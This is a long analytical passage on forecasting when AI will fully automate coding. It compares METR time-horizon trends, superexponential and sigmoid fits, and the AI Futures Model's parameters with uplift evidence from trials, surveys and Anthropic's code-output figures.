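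Another argument, which applies earlier on the curve, is about skills. To finish a long project, people break it into parts, notice mistakes, change plans and learn what they don't yet know. *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that these general skills work at any length, so going from one second to one day should require more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although the ratios are similar. Lifland similarly compares going from one minute to five with going from 100 years to 500, but admits that he has had trouble stating the intuition in a formally sound way. The argument is plausible for an AI that already handles year-long projects, but forecasters need to know what happens between a few hours and a year, where an AI may still have to acquire most of those skills.

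Lifland also describes a mechanism that METR could observe. He expects the success curve to flatten as AIs get better at long tasks. METR's formula makes it possible to work out what this would do to the horizon. Let a be the logit of the success rate on one-minute tasks and β the slope of the success curve. With the horizon h in minutes,

ln h = a/β

If β stays constant and a rises steadily with progress, the horizon grows exponentially. If β falls steadily towards zero while a stays positive, the horizon becomes infinite. The values METR fitted for Opus 4.5 imply 96.5% success on one-minute tasks. The table, calculated from the formula, keeps that figure fixed and flattens the curve.

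| Slope (β) | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.585 | 4.8 hours |
| 0.4 | 66 hours |
| 0.3 | 1,050 hours |
| 0.2 | 132 work-years |
| 0 | Infinite |

This makes the superexponential view testable. Lifland said the flattening may not have begun. Opus 4.5 has a flatter fitted curve than GPT-5, but that is only one pair of AIs, and the isotonic refit of METR's data suggests that much of the flatness comes from the curve METR chose. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that better data on these slopes could change his forecast a great deal in either direction.

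Lifland chose the value of g mostly by judgement. He first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in the horizon would be, without looking at what they implied for g, to avoid steering the result. He then picked the g that best fit those judgements, giving some weight to how well the curve matched past horizons. He is uneasy about using past horizons because his belief in an eventual upward bend never depended on them.

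### Titotal's critique of the AI 2027 curve

In 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code of the AI 2027 timelines model and published the most detailed criticism of superexponential growth. In that model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, regardless of the AI's starting horizon or the horizon the forecaster requires.

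The starting horizon also hardly matters when the requirement is finite. With a requirement of ten work-years, the figure Lifland used at the time, a horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches it after 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, delays this by only eight months (calculated from the formula, leaving out AI's own contribution to research). The forecast therefore barely responds to what AI can do today, which is the evidence it is supposed to extrapolate.

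This is a property of the formula whenever g is well below 1, so it carries over to the AI Futures Model. But the oddity is largest for absurdly short starting horizons. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need to double about 36 times to reach 15 minutes, and there is no reason to think the same g would apply throughout. The more damaging criticism was that the AI 2027 model fixed the reduction at 10% with no uncertainty, although few other parameters affected the result as much. Lifland has since replaced the fixed value with a distribution.

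Titotal also fitted two three-parameter superexponential curves to METR's data. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could similarly fit the past and place the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland answered that forecasters cannot avoid relying on intuition in this way until they find a trend that more of them agree how to extrapolate.

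titotal reached the opposite conclusion to the AI Futures Project's about skills. An amateur can often finish a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job takes someone with years of experience. AIs learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. If lack of training data is the main obstacle, g could be above 1 for a long stretch. Neither side has measured how much harder it is to move from shorter to longer tasks, so both are relying on different intuitions about programming.

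Trends based on release dates also need a smaller correction for the delay between training and release. The documentation for AI 2027 cited a rumour that OpenAI had held GPT-4 for seven months after its main training, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one month. It treated the shrinking delay as a reason to expect superexponential growth. Titotal showed that shrinking delays make past growth look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The time horizon on METR's current suite doubled 6.5 times in the 32 months between the releases of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, or once every 5.0 months. If the delay fell from seven months to one, the two models finished their main training 38 months apart and each doubling took 5.9 months (calculated).

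### The speed-up since 2024

METR fits a plain exponential to the long-run trend, and it accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.98). In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought an exponential still fitted well enough to make a more complex curve unnecessary. He expected superexponential growth to matter eventually, but probably not before AIs could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that, before that point, it would halve the doubling time from the 170 days he expected, and he put Kokotajlo's estimate at 35%.

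The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, but three of METR's measurements fit both a steady speedup and a single change in growth rate. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. An exponential through the first and last points would have reached GPT-4's horizon eight months before GPT-4's release. A curve through the same two points on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last would have reached it six months after the release. Shortening each doubling by about 6% fits all three points, but so do two exponentials with different growth rates joined end to end. These curves all plot the horizon against calendar time, so if effective compute began to grow faster in 2024, the horizon's growth would have sped up even with g equal to 1.

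A kink could plausibly have come from reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. AI companies began to spend much more on it around 2024. Because it had been a small part of training, they could increase it very quickly, but once it accounts for most of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If this explains the kink, the boost was temporary and the horizon's growth should fall back towards the older rate. Kokotajlo leaned towards this explanation in December 2025, although he believes in superexponential growth. He noted that other benchmarks had sped up too, and there was no theoretical reason to expect those to be superexponential. He still thought it possible that the faster growth was the start of the horizon's climb to infinity. Greenblatt saw a similar pattern in 2025, when the horizon doubled about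 every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024. However, the data were consistent with a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

The growth rate had not fallen back by the spring of 2026. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the 50% horizon rose from 214 minutes to at least 16 hours, doubling every 98 to 112 days, depending on how far METR's March correction lowers GPT-5's figure (calculated). Greenblatt had expected a much slower doubling time of 170 days. This compares only two AIs, and the AI Futures Project considers Mythos Preview to have been above Anthropic's long-term trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The fast growth is evidence against an early end to the reinforcement-learning boost, but a boost that lasts two years would look much the same as a g slightly below 1.

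Whether doublings now get longer or shorter would distinguish the two explanations. In 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks are so expensive to build and to time people on. He feared that nobody would then be able to tell steady exponential growth from growth that accelerates toward infinity. METR's November 2026 update, with its longer tasks, makes that less likely, but each further doubling requires tasks twice as long.

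### The sigmoid forecast and later measurements

Ge, Bastani and Bastani's sigmoid has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. A single sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at that point. On METR's original suite, the longest horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes in August, and interpolating between them gives about 114 minutes in early June. If the curve runs close to those measurements, as its small squared error suggests, its ceiling is about twice that, or 3.8 hours, which later measurements can test.

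The simple sigmoid has failed as a forecast. Opus 4.5, at nearly five hours, exceeded its 3.8-hour ceiling in the month the data end. That result alone could have been an accident, given its wide confidence interval, but Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview about 16, three and four times the ceiling. Some of the rise comes from METR's switch to a new task suite, and METR's measurements are unreliable near the top of the range. Neither could plausibly reduce these horizons to 3.8 hours, since even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours.

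Ge and colleagues' two-part version is harder to dismiss because it levels off later, with inflection points in November 2024 for basic abilities and on 6 June 2026 for reasoning. But it follows METR's original exponential until about July 2026, and that exponential is also too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 138 minutes, it would have been about 4.2 hours in February 2026 (calculated), when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

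The theory behind the two-part version is more useful than the fit. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first. As each technology matures, its contribution levels off, so the overall growth rate falls in steps until the last technology is exhausted. With a fixed set of technologies, doublings therefore take longer and longer, whereas a g below 1 makes them shorter. A new breakthrough adds another sigmoid and can restore the old rate. Continued exponential growth depends on whether breakthroughs keep arriving, which Ge and colleagues say cannot be determined from the data.

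The later measurements do not rule out every sigmoid, because one with a ceiling of a thousand hours would still look exponential today. But anyone who expects the horizon to level off soon now needs a reason other than the curve fitted to 2025 data.

### The horizon an Automated Coder needs

The extrapolation needs an endpoint, and the proposed endpoints differ by a factor of about a thousand. METR's 2025 paper used one month, or 167 working hours, as a threshold for AI that could transform the economy. One reason was that new employees become useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might learn a job's context as they do. For the AI 2027 model, one forecaster thought a six-week horizon would be enough for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two work-years, while Lifland's interval extended to 1,200 years.

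In the AI Futures Model, Lifland sets the time horizon required for the Automated Coder at about 125 to 130 years, while Kokotajlo started with 3 years and later lowered his figure to 1. Lifland's central estimate rose from ten years even though the Automated Coder is an easier milestone than the superhuman coder, which had to match what a company's human coders could do if they were 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous.

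Lifland expects a horizon of a few months on real work to be enough, but he doubts that METR's tasks represent real work, so he allows for a benchmark horizon hundreds of times longer. If three months of real work corresponds to 125 years on the benchmark, the ratio is 500, or about nine doublings. The 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between METR's contractors and its maintainers accounts for two to four of those doublings. The other five or more must come from untidy instructions, teamwork and everything else the tasks leave out, but nobody has measured how much these factors contribute.

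It is also unclear what the longer horizons would mean. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gave it the usual feedback, or whether it could do the entire job alone. This question has no right answer because METR's tasks involve no interaction with people.

The choice of required horizon is also tied to the choice of g. Kokotajlo said that if he switched to an exponential trend, he might also have to change the required horizon, because he would be defining the horizon differently. On his natural definition, an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and g must fall below 1 at some point. On a benchmark definition, a finite horizon may be enough, and g can stay at 1. Someone who changes g on the model's website without changing the required horizon may therefore combine incompatible definitions.

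Greenblatt doesn't use horizons beyond one month at 80% reliability, because he thinks they no longer have a clear interpretation or a predictable relation to what AIs can do in practice. Instead, he directly estimates the time from that point until AI can automate all research engineering, with a median of about two years. At his expected pace of one doubling every 170 days, two years is 4.3 doublings, which would take the horizon from one month to about 1.6 work-years (calculated). His estimate already allows for AI speeding up research, so the equivalent horizon would be longer than 1.6 work-years, but it is probably much closer to Kokotajlo's figures than to Lifland's.

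His approach replaces the horizon, which nobody can interpret, but it still relies on a guess because nobody has measured the waiting time he uses instead. It does keep that guess separate from METR's data, whereas a requirement of 125 years makes the guess look like a point on METR's chart. The AI Futures Project conceded in August 2026 that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

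## Setting the midpoint and slope from evidence

A forecaster can also set the automation curve's midpoint and slope by estimating how much AI helps programmers now and how fast that help is growing. Kwa argued for this method in February 2026, and the AI Futures Project adopted a version of it in August. Its advantage over using the time horizon depends on how well forecasters can measure AI's help to programmers.

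### Three free quantities and two ways to fix them

The part of the AI Futures Model that converts capability into coding labour has three free quantities, which the AI Futures Project set out in its August update:

- The uplift that AI gives coders today.
- The spread of difficulty among coding tasks. AI might become able to do nearly all of them within a narrow range of capability, or a long tail of tasks might remain after it can do most.
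- The capability at which the Automated Coder arrives and AI alone can do every coding task.

The time-horizon anchor supplies the Automated Coder's capability directly, and the slope follows from it. Suppose Amdahl's law holds, the ceiling is 105% and parallel uplift is 2 today, so AI automates half of all coding. Full automation is then 3.1 logistic units away. In the previous section's examples, the horizon reached 125 work-years after a 1,300-fold increase in effective compute when g was 0.9, and a 2.8 million-fold increase when the trend was exponential. Dividing the natural log of each increase by 3.1 gives a 1/v of 2.3 and 4.8, respectively (calculated). Changing g therefore also changes how fast automation is rising today, although g is a judgement about very long tasks.

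The uplift anchor works in the opposite direction. The forecaster fixes the slope by specifying how fast uplift minus one is growing now, and the model then calculates the capability at which the Automated Coder arrives. If uplift minus one doubles every five months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, 1/v in this example is 1.6 and full automation needs a 150-fold increase in effective compute.

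The uplift anchor depends heavily on the assumed ceiling because changing the ceiling moves the curve's endpoint, whereas with a time-horizon anchor it only reshapes the curve between two fixed points. The table keeps today's uplift at 2 and its doubling time at five months (calculated under Amdahl's law with steady growth in effective compute).

| Ceiling | Growth in E until full automation | Time until full automation |
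|---|---|---|
| 101% | 1,300-fold | 34 months |
| 105% | 150-fold | 23 months |
| 120% | 33-fold | 16 months |

The full model gives different numbers, because tasks substitute for one another a little and AI labour is limited. But even if we measured today's uplift and its growth rate perfectly, we still wouldn't know how difficult the last tasks are.

### The three-parameter model

The AI Futures Project also offers a model with only three parameters, which it considers the best simple way to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

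time to Automated Coder = T × log₂((U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were 2x for current coding uplift (U_now), 20x for the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives (U_AC), and 5 months for the doubling time of uplift minus one (T). On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

His lower bound for today's uplift was about 1.04x. To reach the required 20x from there, uplift minus one has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 8.9 doublings, or 44 months. The table, calculated from the formula, shows how this time depends on today's uplift and the doubling time.

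| Uplift now | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 31 months | 44 months | 89 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 23 months | 33 months | 66 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4x | 2.7 | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

Moving from 2x to 1.04x cuts AI's measured contribution by a factor of 25 but only about doubles the wait. Doubling the doubling time has nearly the same effect, so the growth rate is worth examining at least as closely as the current level.

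The five-month doubling time can be converted into Kwa's slope. Under Amdahl's law with a ceiling of 100%, uplift minus one grows as effective compute to the power v, so

1/v = T × ln 13/ln 2

with T in years and effective compute growing 13-fold a year. Five months gives a 1/v of 1.54, at the steep end of Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2. In METR's February note, Kwa adds that his colleague David Rein would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2, which corresponds to doubling times of about 7 to 14 months. Kokotajlo's automation curve is steeper than any Rein considers likely.

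The true gap is probably wider, because Kokotajlo's uplift measures how much faster coders work, while Kwa's counts extra workers. If serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift, as the AI Futures Model roughly assumes, a serial uplift of 2x is a parallel uplift of 4x. Parallel uplift minus one then doubles every 3.7 months, which gives a 1/v of about 1.2 (calculated), outside Kwa's range.

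### The revenue anchor and the weights

The third anchor is revenue. The AI Futures Project models the leading AI developer's annualised revenue as an exponential function of its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then guesses a company's revenue when it first reaches the Automated Coder. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The project expects growth to slow, so its median estimates for the current rate are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At those rates, a tenfold error in the revenue guess moves the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by 14 to 17 months (calculated).

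Revenue also depends on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers and how much profit it makes on that service. In the comments on the August post by the AI Futures Project, one reader argued that trial projects and financing deals could keep revenue growing even if capability did not improve. Another argued that competition between equally good companies could limit revenue while capability rose. Both mechanisms are plausible, so revenue is better evidence of how useful customers find AI than of how close AI is to working without programmers.

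The project's authors give uplift the most weight, partly because they find it easier to say how much uplift the Automated Coder requires than what time horizon or revenue it requires. Kokotajlo's settings give uplift a weight of 49.9%, according to a reader who quoted the forecast page. The full model's median requirement is 32x uplift and Kokotajlo's is 20x, but switching between them changes the simple forecast by only 3.5 months. For the time horizon, Lifland requires 125 years and Kokotajlo requires one year. These are seven doublings apart, or 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months (calculated). The authors also think uplift minus one follows an exponential more closely than the horizon does, though they acknowledge that the horizon is easier to measure.

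All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the parameters for every method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters, and the authors concede that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

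One reader asked how any speed-up could show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers, since multiplying what programmers produce gives a company without programmers nothing. Someone replied in the comments that speed-up works as a proxy because AI will take over coding gradually until it does all of it. The reader then suggested that top programmers might reach speed-ups far beyond 32x before any manager could do without them, or that managers might use AI directly well before programmers reached 32x.

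The outcome depends on how well AI's work substitutes for people's. If the two were perfect substitutes, an AI workforce that matched the human one would qualify as an Automated Coder, even with a parallel uplift of only 2. If every task is essential, parallel uplift can reach 100 while 1% of the tasks still need a person. The 20x and 32x figures therefore depend on the model's assumption that coding tasks substitute poorly for one another.

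### Randomised trials

Randomised trials are the most direct way to measure uplift. METR ran its first one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed the tasks they planned to do. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Its second trial, which started in August 2025, included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The uplift column below is calculated from the change in working time.

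| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04x comes from the new developers, but METR regards the second trial as an unreliable measure of AI's effect. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

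Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submit and 70% on those they hold back, which would take up 30% of their working time without AI. Because of this selection, the trial would measure an uplift of 1.04x, while the true figure would be 1.31x (calculated). METR thinks selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers, which would limit the bias, but the missing developers are the ones who use AI most. The measurements also became less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

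The early trial poses a different problem for the three-parameter model. At 0.84x, uplift minus one is negative, and doubling a negative number can never produce 19. The exponential can start only once uplift exceeds 1x, and just above 1x a small error in measured uplift causes a large error in the doubling time. If uplift rises from 1.05x to 1.5x in a year, uplift minus one doubles every 3.6 months, but if the starting value is 1.15x, it doubles every 6.9 months.

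### What people say about their own uplift

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can reach people who refuse to work without AI, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without it. Developers in METR's early-2025 study thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them by about as much.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful work people produced with it (value). A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard might save two days on something hardly worth doing, so speed can exceed value. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR considers value the better guide to how much AI speeds up research.

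Two of the value questions roughly correspond to serial and parallel uplift. For the first, respondents estimated how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. For the second, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, the team would need to replace them. METR expected higher answers to the second, because people working in parallel get in one another's way, but the answers were not clearly higher. The square-root rule in the AI Futures Model predicts a clear gap at these levels, since a serial uplift of 1.4x would correspond to a parallel uplift of about 2x. The lack of a clear gap is only weak evidence against the rule, because respondents may not have thought about the effort of coordinating copies of themselves.

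METR also asked the same people to estimate value uplift at different dates. Their median estimates were 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. The first two figures imply that uplift minus one doubled every 6.9 months. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, this gives a 1/v of 2.1, which is within both Kwa's range and Rein's. The forecast implies a much longer doubling time of 20 months and a 1/v of 6.3. These doubling times and 1/v values are calculated from the survey medians. The series has the advantage of using one sample and one question, but the 2025 figure relies on people's memory of a year in which METR's trial found a slowdown.

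The level of uplift reported in the survey is also doubtful. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains, reported the lowest value uplift of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

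Anthropic's surveys of its staff suggest much faster growth. Among staff in the top 30 for use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median uplift with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.25x in September 2025. In a survey of 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, estimates ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a mean of 2.5x. An April 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview found a geometric mean of 4x. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes a poll of 130 research staff whose median answer was also about 4x.

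If uplift rises from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, uplift minus one grows 12-fold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term capability trend. It treats Mythos Preview as if it had come out when the trend would have reached its score. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time further to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly.

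The project argues that staff exaggeration matters little for the growth rate unless it is increasing. This is right if people overstate uplift minus one by the same factor each time. But the surveys covered different groups and used different averages, and an earlier survey casts doubt on the starting point. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were the newest models, Anthropic staff reported a 50% productivity gain (1.5x), higher than the 1.25x that a different group later reported for a better AI. If the starting point is 1.5x, uplift minus one doubles 2.6 times by the time uplift reaches 4x, instead of 3.6 times.

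The exaggeration may also have grown, because the gap between speed and value widens as people use AI for more work they would otherwise have skipped. In that earlier survey, 27% of the work staff did with Claude's help was work they would not have done without it. If 1.25x was right in September and value uplift in April was really 2x, uplift minus one doubled twice in seven months. Applying the same correction for Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of about six months (calculated), close to both Kokotajlo's figure and the one from METR's survey.

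A literal 4x productivity gain is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. On one straightforward reading, given in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the figure means that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour. METR's July note on Anthropic cites a rule from Greenblatt that the speed of AI research grows as labour uplift to the power 0.55 if compute stays the same. A labour uplift of 4x would then make research about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). But Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview described the acceleration from AI as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Either the exponent is too high or staff were not reporting labour uplift in this sense.

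### Why 80% of the code does not mean fivefold uplift

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If 80% of the code were 80% of the work, Amdahl's law would give an uplift of 5. But programmers spend much of their time deciding what to build, checking results and talking to colleagues, and the lines AI writes may be the ones a person could have written fastest.

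Suppose an engineer spends half their time coding, and AI writes 80% of the lines, which would have taken half of that coding time. If checking those lines takes a quarter as long as writing them would have, the engineer needs 81% of the original time for the same work, an uplift of only 1.23x (calculated).

The share of code also doesn't show whether AI is replacing human coding or adding to it. An 80% share is compatible with people writing as much code as before while AI adds four times that amount. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If people wrote up to 20% of that, they could have been writing up to 1.6 times as much as before (calculated), though the true amount is probably smaller, since Kwa says people at AI companies now write very little by hand.

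The amount of code is more informative than the share, and Kwa used it in the July note to estimate research uplift. His simplest formula, which gave the 2.8x mentioned earlier, takes the square root of the increase in code and assumes AI helps with nothing else. He then varied how well code substitutes for other work (the elasticity of substitution) and found that the estimate hardly changed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Time now spent coding | Research uplift |
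|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they will produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel at an eightfold increase. Kwa rules out an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which he finds implausible.

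These estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. When Kwa allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, the estimated uplift fell to 2.3x to 2.7x. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x.

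Kwa settled on about 2.5x, but his colleague Nate Rush thought he was relying too heavily on one metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that perhaps half of it had very little value. That would leave only about 2.5 times as much real code, or an uplift of 1.6x by Kwa's simplest formula (calculated). At METR, people have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also spend more time coding because AI has made it more fun.

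Other methods that start from AI's output have the same difficulty. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR technical staff finished their work with Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on uplift because they cover only the tasks people chose to give to AI. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed to produce their output by hand. It also treats the result as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

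Anthropic's code output figures have the advantage of covering three consecutive quarters. Output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. These figures imply research uplifts of 1.58x, 2.41x and 2.83x under Kwa's simplest formula. The doubling time of uplift minus one was 3.6 months over the whole period, but it lengthened from 2.3 months in the first half to 8 months in the second (calculated, treating the figures as three months apart).

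Correcting for longer code makes this growth look faster. Dividing all three code figures by 1.83 lowers the latest uplift from 2.8x to 2.1x and the first from 1.58x to 1.17x, so uplift minus one starts at only 0.17. Its doubling time over the whole period falls from 3.6 months to 2.2. A forecaster who discounts today's uplift should therefore apply the same discount to past uplift before estimating the trend, which may give an earlier date.

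### A slope from two points

In the comments on the LessWrong version of Kwa's February post, Kwa and Lifland disagreed about how much such data can settle. Kwa had claimed that even rough estimates of uplift could narrow a forecast much more than the time horizon does. Lifland was sceptical, so Kwa tried to show that uplift already counted against the AI Futures Model's longest timelines. Those timelines put the Automated Coder as late as 2049 if the time horizon grew only exponentially.

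Kwa took the median estimate of uplift at the start of 2026 from the AI Futures Model's website, 1.6x, which implies 37.5% automation under Amdahl's law. He assumed that AI had automated at most 20% a year earlier. Taking 20% as the starting point, the logit of the automated share rose by 0.88 that year, from −1.39 to −0.51, while the time horizon grew about eightfold. Reaching 95% automation requires a further rise of 3.46 logits, which at the same slope takes 3.9 more eightfold increases in the time horizon. Kwa estimates that this would bring the horizon to 14 years.

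Kwa chose 95% because that level in his model roughly corresponds to full coding automation in Lifland's. A horizon of 14 years is much shorter than the 125 years Lifland requires, and Kwa concluded that the Automated Coder should arrive before about 2045 even if the horizon grows only exponentially. The slope would be at least this steep if AI had automated less than 20% at the start of 2025.

Lifland replied that 1.6x was out of date and that the website should have shown 1.8x, but it hadn't been updated after a late parameter change. The correction raises the starting share to 44.4% and makes the slope steeper, so the horizon at 95% falls from 14 years to about one year. The table shows the same calculation for other shares in Kwa's range for January 2026, with the share a year earlier kept at 20% (calculated from Kwa's inputs).

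| Uplift at the start of 2026 | Automated share | Logits gained in 2025 | Years to 95% at that pace | Horizon at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33x | 25% | 0.29 | 14 | 19 billion years |
| 1.6x | 37.5% | 0.88 | 3.9 | 14 years |
| 1.8x | 44.4% | 1.16 | 2.7 | 1.1 years |
| 2x | 50% | 1.39 | 2.1 | 4 months |

The calculated horizon can range from four months to longer than the age of the universe, so it is not useful as a threshold. Small errors grow because the calculation extends a one-year change over several more years, and each year multiplies the horizon by eight. The time to 95% is less sensitive to small errors. Going from 1.6x to 1.8x shortens it by only 1.2 years, although it still ranges from 2 to 14 years over the whole table.

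The conversion from uplift to automated share matters as much as the uplift figure. The AI Futures Model lets tasks substitute weakly for one another. With ρ = −2 and free AI labour, a parallel uplift of 1.8x requires 32% automation instead of 44%. Repeating Kwa's calculation with 32% gives a horizon of about 480 years, well above Lifland's requirement. So the corrected uplift supports Kwa's conclusion under his assumption about substitution but undermines it under Lifland's.

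Lifland objected mainly that forecasters knew too little about current uplift, its trend, and whether automation follows a logistic curve. Kwa agreed that they needed better data. He estimated parallel uplift at 1.4x to 2.5x and called this an educated guess, but argued that the AI Futures Project's ranges for the time horizon were guesses too. Another commenter warned that removing an uncertain parameter from a model can make its forecast look more precise than it is. Kwa replied that direct data on uplift would bypass the poorly understood link between the time horizon and automation.

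Kwa's qualitative point still holds after the arithmetic. If AI gave almost no help before 2025 and a great deal by 2026, automation must have been rising steeply, and a forecast that puts nearly full automation decades away needs a reason for the slowdown. Lifland and Kwa agreed that using uplift directly could plausibly be the better method by the end of 2026, and the AI Futures Project gave it the most weight of any method in August.

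Forecasters could measure the slope with less reliance on people's memories. METR wants to survey the same participants again, which would avoid the changes in sample that weaken Anthropic's series. Kwa also suggests giving older AIs the tasks that people now hand to newer ones. Because the tasks would be the same, the difference in how much each AI completes would show how much a known gain in capability had increased automation.

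## How the assumptions move the forecast dates

### Kwa's model by hand

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, Kwa's formula gives the date of 99% automation directly. In January 2026 his inputs imply 13-fold growth a year. Starting from an automated share f₀, the number of years until AI automates 99% of AI research and development is

T = (1/v) × (ln 99 − ln(f₀/(1−f₀)))/ln 13

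The table gives T for three slopes and three starting shares (all calculated from the formula).

| 1/v | From 25% | From 37.5% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 2.85 | 6.3 years | 5.7 years | 5.1 years |
| 4.2 | 9.3 years | 8.4 years | 7.5 years |

Moving the slope across Kwa's range changes the date by 5.4 years when the starting share is 37.5%, while moving the starting share across his range changes it by only 1.2 years when 1/v is 2.85. The slope has the larger effect, as it does on the required growth in effective compute, because it multiplies the whole distance to 99%, while the starting share only changes the length of that distance. The growth rate of effective compute also scales the whole time to 99%. If it were fivefold a year instead of 13-fold, the middle estimate would rise from 5.7 years to 9.0.

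Kwa's simulation also includes the speed-up from automation, the diminishing returns to software research, and a slowdown in the growth of inputs. The number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and the rate then falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Stepping through his equations with every parameter in the middle of its range gives 99% automation between August 2032 and January 2033, depending on whether the slowdown starts at the beginning or the end of 2029. The hand calculation gives September 2031, so over this period the slower input growth and diminishing returns delay the date by about a year more than automation brings it forward.

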